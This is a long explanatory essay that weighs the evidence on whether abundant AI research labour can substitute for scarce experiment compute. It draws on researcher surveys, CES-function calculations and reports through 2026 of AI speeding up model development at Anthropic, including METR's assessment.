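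Research in this contest is also cheap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed contributors and estimated that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. If that price stayed constant, doubling the speed of training would cost about $175,000. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of both the agents and their experiments. Human contributors kept improving for much longer. Since experiments in this contest are cheap, the agents seem more likely to have run short of good ideas than of compute, although their published curve comes from a single run.

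The main doubt about contest methods is whether they work at the frontier, and at least one did. Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters during training, became known by setting records in the contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Small experiments were enough to find Muon, but Moonshot had to modify it before using it because training became unstable in larger models.

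DeepSeek is a more famous example but harder to interpret. US export controls limited the company to H800 chips, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100. Its V3 model took 2.8 million H800-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 11 times as many hours (30.8 million) on the better chips. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the chips and several methods differed at once, and they can't separate the contribution of better training data.

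Those figures cover only the final training runs and exclude the compute DeepSeek used to develop its methods, which is the relevant figure for judging whether labour can replace experiments. The methods that helped most, such as mixture of experts, are also compute-dependent. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money, which suggests that it could not easily replace chips with researchers.

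But DeepSeek already had good evidence for V3's main design from a much smaller model. Before V3, it had built a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters that matched Meta's LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 42 times as many. Even the smaller model, though, would cost far more to train than a contest entrant could afford.

### Finding a method and profiting from it

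Much of the disagreement comes from treating two quantities as one: the compute researchers need to find a method and see that it is promising, and the compute at which the method helps most. Josephson and the MIT group mainly measure the second, but the argument for a speed ceiling depends on the first.

The 20–50-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues credit to the Transformer comes from the original translation experiments of 2017. (Josephson's post gives the range as 10–50.) The basic Transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 operations, against 7.7 × 10^19 for the best rival, a 23-fold difference. A larger version needed 2.3 × 10^19 and performed about as well as a combination of older models that needed 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold difference. These experiments were substantial at the time, but the basic model used only about one four-thousandth of the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

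Even smaller tests would have revealed the Transformer's advantage. In the MIT experiments, a modern Transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of the 2023 scale. For text, this contradicts Sanderson and colleagues' claim that older designs are more efficient than Transformers at small scale, which they base on a study of speech models. The MIT group had the benefit of hindsight, though, since it knew which design to test and its Transformer included years of later refinements.

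Researchers can also detect scale-dependence without large runs, by training several small models of different sizes and comparing how quickly each design improves with size. Sparse attention would have looked like a failure to anyone who tested only the 50-million-parameter model, but a second test at twice the size would have shown it catching up. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. Those experiments could not establish whether the Transformer's lead at 2023 scale is 500-fold or 30,000-fold, but a company deciding which design to try next only needs to know that the lead is growing.

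This approach can fail. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used small runs to work out how to divide compute between model size and data, and they recommended too little data. By the MIT group's formula, the mistake wasted almost no compute at 10^19 operations, so a test of that size would not have exposed it, but it wasted nearly three quarters of the compute at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the runs, and partly to leaving out some of the parameters and to a badly chosen training schedule. More careful work on the same small models could have avoided the last two mistakes, so better thinking would have saved some compute here as well.

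Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho shares Davidson's view that some methods, such as training from human feedback, were of little use on models as weak as GPT-2. But he thinks people could have thought of these methods at the time and lacked only a way to show that they worked.

The basic idea of mixture of experts dates from 1991, and researchers applied it to language models in 2017, but its largest gains came later, in models trained with more than 10^23 operations. If many good ideas already exist but lack the compute they need, a million automated researchers who produce more ideas will help less than their number suggests.

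Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said that the company's researchers try many ideas at small scale, repeat the promising ones at medium scale, and take the survivors to larger experiments before adding them to the final model. He thought automation that made this search 100 times faster would be very valuable. In such a process, labour and small runs can replace many of the large tests, but not the last one. Researchers can also learn more from each large test by trying several changes at once, which they would have to do anyway because innovations overlap.

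Josephson comes close to the same view in his reply to Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He thinks "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading company, and that experiments of this size probably reveal promising compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. If he is right, compute still matters a lot, but the strict version of the near-frontier view is wrong. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of a σ of about zero for near-frontier experiments would then apply to an input that researchers need only occasionally.

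### When training compute is fixed too

Scale-dependence is another problem for a software intelligence explosion, even if discoveries take little compute. With hardware held fixed, the largest possible training run stops growing, and so does the benefit of methods that help more at larger scales. Past software progress, and any r calculated from it, would then be a poor guide to future progress.

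Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas. In the usual one, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. Once A is larger than T, capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute, even if automated researchers discover much better algorithms.

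They consider the MIT results conclusive evidence against the usual formula. That seems too strong for an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the GPT-2 contest suggests that progress at a fixed scale can be fast. They also argue that the past may mislead in the other direction, because companies expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would work well with more of it. If compute stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many university groups already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

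Better data could be another way around the limit. Ho thinks it explains much of recent software progress, partly because capabilities improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. His example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so this technique reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but may not produce new ones. Building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning may be more promising, since it takes a lot of labour and can add new skills.

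Ho concludes that large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. He still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. That is within Davidson's range of 10–40% for the same event, so their forecasts are not very far apart even though they disagree about the strength of the bottleneck.

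### Trials that would measure substitution directly

All this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose three ways to do so. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

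The survey results can be interpreted using a CES function. Let a be the factor by which progress speeds up with twice the researchers, b the factor with twice the compute, and c the factor with both doubled. Researchers and compute are complements if a × b is smaller than c, and substitutes if it is larger. If a × b equals c, the function is Cobb-Douglas.

The third question matters because doubling everything may not double progress when researchers duplicate one another's work. Take the reader who guessed that Anthropic would do research 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers and 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips. Those guesses would imply a σ of about 0.46 if doubling both inputs doubled the pace, but exactly 1 if it raised the pace only 1.77-fold, the product of the two guesses.

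A survey about doubling the number of researchers would probably be too imprecise, however, because a modest increase in labour has nearly the same effect whether the speed ceiling is low or absent. With α = 0.5 and no duplicated work, doubling the researchers would raise the pace by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0. The survey could still rule out extreme values of σ, such as zero, at which doubling the researchers would achieve nothing.

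Randomised trials could use much larger differences in the ratio of labour to compute. No company can give a team 100 times its usual staff, but it can produce the same ratio by giving a normal team a hundredth of its usual compute. Under the formula, that team would work at 3.9% of the normal pace if ρ is −0.4 and at 10% if ρ is 0. This gap might be measurable with enough teams and enough time for each to adapt its methods. The company would have to keep the teams from borrowing one another's discoveries. It would also have to test their best methods at the same large scale, because a team with little compute might otherwise look successful for finding methods that work only in small models.

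AI labour would make it possible to increase the number of workers 100-fold as well. But the result would apply to the agents in the trial, and more capable ones might use each experiment better. METR's study of agents in the GPT-2 contest comes fairly close to this design. It varied how much the agents could spend, but one budget paid for both thinking and experiments, so it can't show how well one replaces the other.

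In mid-September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed all three proposals as data they would like, and cited no results from any of them. The unpublished laboratory results that Besiroglu mentioned would be a weaker substitute, because teams that managers gave more compute may also have had better researchers or easier problems.

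## What AI researchers expect from abundant labour and scarce compute

Without such trials, the closest substitute is the judgement of people who design and run experiments. Some of them have guessed how much faster they would work with far more labour, or how much slower with far less compute. Each guess implies a value of ρ in the CES function.

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and how much of it AI might take over. All eight expected automation in the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two thought AI agents could turn a plain-language description into a working experiment within five years. By contrast, one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The optimists look closer to right so far, since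 OpenAI says it reached its "automated research intern" two years later.

These interviews do not yield a value of ρ, because Owen asked which tasks AI could do, not how much faster research would go. He lists compute bottlenecks among the unknowns that will determine whether speeding up tasks speeds up projects.

### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 about the pace of research with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, which would multiply labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra chips. A real company would have to take at least some of those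 chips from other uses, so the scenario is generous about compute.

Each researcher estimated how long the company would then need to make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The implied ρ is the value at which [0.5 + 0.5 × 900^ρ]^(1/ρ) equals the speed-up.

| Researcher | Ordinary progress | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Speed-up | Implied ρ | Implied ρ, software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
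| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 | −1.0 to −0.75 | −0.62 to −0.47 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 | −0.62 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 | −0.75 to −0.56 | −0.47 to −0.35 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | −0.62 | −0.39 |
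| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.23 to −0.08 |

The last column is the better guide because the researchers were estimating overall AI progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs that extra labour does not speed up. If overall progress is three times as fast, software must be improving five times as fast, since the average of five and one is three. The conversion is rough for the longer periods because experiment compute would grow during them.

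The median is −0.35 when each researcher's shortest period is used, close to the −0.4 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing and below the range of −0.2 to 0 that Davidson considers most likely. This counts 30 copies as 30 times the labour, but one participant warned that extra engineers can slow a project down by making work for each other. If 30 copies provided only about 5.5 times the labour (the square root of 30), the median would rise to −0.27, still below Davidson's range.

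Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, although the lowest answer is 1.5. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow over longer periods. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow, which would make sense if companies gradually learn to use abundant labour. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink, which would make sense if the easy gains run out first.

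### Getting more from each experiment

Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. The interviewers then asked how far labour could relieve it. Except where noted in the table, the answers are speed-ups of the experimental part of a project.

| Change | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
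| No bugs | 30% | 1.5–2 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | 5% |
| Better-designed experiments | 15% | Less than from fixing bugs | 2–4 times | 2–5 times | 10–15% |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 5% | More than from fixing bugs | 10 times | "Massively" faster | 15–20% |
| Better priorities | 20%, whole project | About the same as from fixing bugs | 10–100 times, whole project | Little | 5%, whole project |

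Participants disagree partly because they define "bug" differently. One would count an experiment that addresses a misguided question as a bug, and thought that avoiding all such mistakes would save a lot. Ordinary coding errors waste less compute in large runs, because researchers usually find them in smaller ones first. Extra labour would help small experiments more, since writing the code often takes longer than running it.

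The participants also disagreed about how well people already choose experiments. One thought competent researchers choose almost as well as possible, and noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve on their choices. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a company that picked more of those would progress much faster. Labour could replace much more compute if the second view is right, but nobody in the interviews offered data for either.

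These estimates don't fit well with the overall speed-ups the same researchers gave. Researcher 3's four gains multiply to a factor of 400 to 20,000, but the overall estimate was 20. Researcher 5's multiply to only about 1.5, but the overall estimate was at least 3. Some mismatch is expected, because the gains overlap (stopping a run early saves less if the run is already small) and because labour also helps outside experiments. But a gap as wide as Researcher 3's suggests that the individual numbers are little more than impressions.

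Some participants suggested ways around the compute bottleneck. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, takes little compute, and one participant thought a shortage of skilled people limits it more than compute does. Another expected the company to put its AI workers into paid jobs and spend the income on chips. That would work, but only as fast as chipmakers could deliver.

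### Better researchers in place of more researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) later published in full, in *Takeoff Forecast*, the survey of eight researchers that Davidson used to argue for a higher ρ. They ran it between November 2024 and March 2025, and describe the respondents as friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves guessed that replacing median staff with top staff would give a gain of four times, while the respondents' median answer was 6.25 times. For "research taste" alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, the median was 3.25 times.

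Converting this into ρ requires knowing how many median researchers one top researcher is worth, which the survey did not measure. We can instead calculate how much labour the speed-up would take at different values of ρ. With α = 0.5, a 6.25-fold speed-up at fixed compute takes 39 times the labour if ρ is 0, about 116 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 500 times if ρ is −0.3. If ρ is below −0.38, no amount of labour is enough. The survey answer and the value from manufacturing can therefore both be right only if having better researchers is not equivalent to having more labour.

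Kokotajlo and Lifland treat research taste as a multiplier on what a company learns from each experiment, so it has its own limit, separate from the one set by the CES production function. They believe this limit is far above human level because the best researchers are much better than the good ones. They extrapolate this from eight guesses about human staff, and their forecasts depend heavily on it. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to *Takeoff Forecast*, better coding matters less and less as experiment compute runs short, and taste drives the fastest scenarios.

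### A tenth of the compute, or ten times as much

Researchers may find it easier to imagine a different compute budget than 900 times the staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland report two informal polls on this. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In the other poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times for the same increase, and thought that a tenth of their compute would leave them at 0.6 of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for frontier research, which uses more compute. The Gemini researcher whom Inference Magazine quotes estimated a much larger speedup, about five times with ten times the compute.

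With labour unchanged and α = 0.5, these answers imply wildly different values of ρ.

| Who guessed | Change in compute | Pace, as a multiple of today's | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safety researchers | A tenth | 0.6 | None; even ρ = 1 gives only 0.55 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for frontier research | A tenth | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Six safety researchers | Ten times | 1.18 | −4.2 |
| Twitter respondents | Ten times | 1.2–2 | −3.8 to −0.8 |
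| Gemini researcher | Ten times | 5 | 0.78 |

Assuming that α is 0.5 makes the Gemini researcher, who thinks compute is very scarce, look like someone who thinks labour can easily replace it. Answers to a question about compute mostly reflect how much compute matters to that person today, which is α, and separating α from ρ takes a pair of answers. An α of 0.12 and a ρ of −0.6 reproduce both of the safety researchers' medians almost exactly, so these six people need little compute but see it as a strong complement to their labour. Six responses are far too few to rely on, but asking the same pair of questions at a frontier company would be informative.

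### Greenblatt's calibration

Greenblatt used the same kind of guess to estimate whether software progress could accelerate without more hardware. He supposed that researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, after adapting to it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the compute exponent is then log10(2.5), or about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour:

F = K^0.4 × L^0.6

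He assumed that compute had recently grown 4-fold a year and software efficiency 3- to 4-fold. He put labour growth at 2-fold a year after adjusting for quality, then reduced this to 1.6-fold because large teams are less efficient.

He first calculated that doubling labour would multiply the pace of software progress by 2.3, enough for it to accelerate. A reader pointed out that this result depended on the arbitrary choice to measure growth over one year, and redid the calculation with continuous growth rates. Greenblatt accepted the correction. With software growing 3.5-fold a year, it gives

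r = ln(3.5) / (0.4 × ln(4) + 0.6 × ln(1.6)) ≈ 1.5

With compute fixed, the result is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, which is slightly below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. If software grows 4-fold a year instead, the result would be 0.99.

The guess of 2.5 determines the outcome. At 2.3, the result crosses the threshold.

| Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Compute exponent | Result with fixed compute (above 1 means acceleration) |
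|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (the six safety researchers) | 0.22 | 1.45 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| 2.5 times (Greenblatt) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 4.6 times | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The last row uses an exponent of about two thirds from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's budget. No researcher could reliably distinguish a 2x slowdown from a 2.5x slowdown, let alone in a situation they have never worked in.

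Davidson also thought Greenblatt had undervalued smarter models, and that doubling the efficiency of algorithms is worth about two doublings of labour, not one, which would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8. He argued too that compute's share would rise as compute became scarce, meaning that ρ is below 0. On balance he thought Greenblatt should be more confident in an explosion, and Greenblatt raised his estimate from roughly 50% to about 60%. That estimate was for gains of more than 500-fold above the existing trend, or at least five years of ordinary software progress.

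The calibration can't show whether there is a speed ceiling, because it assumes ρ is 0. A 2.5-fold slowdown also fits an α of 0.29 and a ρ of −0.4, which imply a ceiling of about 22 times today's pace. With α fixed at 0.5, the same guessed slowdown implies a ρ of 0.36 and no ceiling.

### People who have never had unlimited colleagues

Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and says they probably best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends. If choosing respondents this way biased the results, it probably made the estimated speed-ups too high and the compute bottleneck look too weak.

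Daily experience, on the other hand, may lead AI researchers to overestimate how much scarce compute would limit progress. Staff at AI companies wait for chips all the time, and they know only methods that suit scarce labour and the compute they have. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that abundant labour would not greatly speed up research because there is already a backlog of experiments to run. But a backlog shows only that more compute would be useful now, which would be true even with ρ at 0. It does not show whether 900 times the labour would find ways to shorten the queue, and nobody has had the chance to learn that at work.

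The guesses are also old. Forethought's interviews took place before the first reasoning models, and all the surveys described here predate the large agent workforces of 2026. A researcher who now directs many agents has at least seen labour grow faster than compute. More recent surveys have mostly covered other topics. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in February–April 2026 about how much more value they create with AI tools. This measures the benefit of today's AI labour, not how far it could replace experiments.

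In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Even a high estimate would be weak evidence about ρ, because with α = 0.5 and enough labour, the pace of software progress can triple at any ρ above −0.63.

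## What happened when companies added AI labour

The researchers who guessed at the effect of 900 times the labour had never worked with anything close to that much. By 2026 some AI companies had enough AI labour to compare such guesses with experience. The comparison is rough because compute, staff and training methods were changing at the same time, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves. But this was probably the first time research labour grew much faster than headcount.

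### The growth of AI labour at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then rose. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.

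The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depends a lot on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. When chief executive Dario Amodei made a similar claim earlier, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put Claude's share of merged lines at more like 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all code that was at all useful is counted, including scripts that run once, but that was hard to measure.

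Staff also report large gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By autumn, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months before with an earlier model, Mythos 5.

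Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below four. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure of how much AI contributes to building its models. It divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated each one every month on a scale from no AI involvement to full automation. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led 1% of the work in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August, according to Globaia, a site that charts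 data on AI. In August AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings. They matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is therefore unclear, and the exact figure of 26% is less reliable than the steep rise.

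### How much faster the models improved

It is unclear how much progress has sped up across the industry. On Globaia's chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best model's score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, or about 14 points a year. The rate has been about 19 points a year since August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, but part of that comes from one model's jump in November 2026, which isn't enough to establish a new trend.

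Anthropic's own data show a larger change. The company checks whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress, and in the public version of its August 2026 risk report it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

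Later estimates varied. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document published with the model, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. METR then published the most thorough assessment so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

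The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses.

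Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR considers this closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, because some of its later gains would then have come from catching up. If other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, 1.4 would be too low.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. The timing is a reason for caution about that estimate, because the faster trend starts in October 2025, while Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026. AI can speed up work it doesn't lead, but METR also thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing over time.

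Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said the effect was hard to quantify exactly.

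Results from tests of research skill are more mixed. In the results that Cunningham and colleagues cite from recent system cards, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. This is a good reason not to take the code figures at face value, since a model that transforms research ought to handle both.

Outsiders also see mostly released models, which are weaker evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That supports an acceleration at Anthropic, but METR measured well-specified tasks, and real research is messier.

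METR's result also surprised people who expected AI to eventually speed up research. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project put the chance of a pace this fast below 4%.

### Less than proportional gains

Labour seems to have grown much more than the pace of progress. The CES function predicts this pattern even without a speed ceiling, so the pattern alone doesn't show a compute bottleneck. The table gives the pace of software progress with experiment compute held fixed and α = 0.5.

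| ρ | 2 times the labour | 4 times the labour | 12 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Comparing METR's estimate with the table requires separating software progress from the rest. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project calculated that if AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of ordinary progress comes from larger training runs, which AI did not speed up, software would have had to improve about 2.4 times as fast.

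With 12 times the labour, a pace 2.4 times the old one implies a ρ of −0.5, slightly below the value from manufacturing, and a ceiling of four times the old pace. With four times the labour, it implies a ρ of about 0.8 and no ceiling. The average over the year since October 2025 probably lies between these two figures, if staff estimates can be trusted at all. The same measured speed-up is therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute, and uncertainty in the speed-up widens the range further.

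Experiment compute was not fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year, though this doesn't show how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different input. If experiment compute grew unusually fast, part of the speed-up METR attributes to AI could have come from running more experiments.

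### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, published two months before METR's assessment, this happens if three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

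These elasticities are percentage responses, not values of σ. The return to research, r, equals 1 under their assumption that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year.

For the last term, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, where ECI is a model's score on the Epoch index, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. This scale simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't affect the result. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives an elasticity of capability with respect to compute of about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute, so doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × ln(2), or about 4.5 points.

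They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × (response of research effort to capability) × 6.5 > 1

The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by roughly 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate doubles research effort. With r = 1, this is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

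To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and use Anthropic's fourfold figure for the end:

ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

This is a gain of about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a gain of e^(16/6.5), or about 12-fold. Staff later told METR they had seen a gain of about 12-fold, but with a model that presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would still be below 15%.

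Both numbers are uncertain. In a METR note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The threshold depends on r, which depends on how fast software improves. If research effort still triples annually, the threshold is about 42% per point when software improves 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate they list. It falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%, when software improves tenfold a year, the highest. The threshold would be higher if new algorithms deliver their gains only as training runs grow, because better software would then add fewer points at a fixed scale.

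The 9% is probably too high as an average. It rests on a self-reported gain that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over 16 points. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs experiments too. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case, or about 3% per point.

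But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so the latest points may well have helped more than the early ones.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research a lot. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. If all other research inputs keep growing as before, software progress would then settle at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the pace without feedback. At 3% per point, it would settle at about 1.2 times that pace. METR's doubled pace is therefore compatible with the finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and Whitfill worked on both studies.

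### Where the extra labour went

Scarce experiment compute may be one reason progress has grown less than labour. Anthropic observes that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time but still use compute. It also thinks that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly results arrive. Its staff produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which could be due to a shortage of chips or of people to follow up the ideas.

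Before METR's report, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. He also saw signs that compute prices might be rising. This might be evidence of an acceleration, because prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, but growing demand from customers raises prices too.

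METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. This is only modest evidence against an imminent speed ceiling, because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR also changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the project and warns that it may have missed some.

There is more direct evidence that the remaining human tasks slow research down. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck when Claude began producing more code. Epoch AI has listed the tasks involved in AI research and development and rated AI's role in them. Its best guess is that AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, allocate compute and decide what to release.

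If people still have to do a fixed part of the work at their old speed, faster AI can speed up only the rest. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and every other task took as long as before. Research would then be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with most of the other tasks, so the true gain could be larger.

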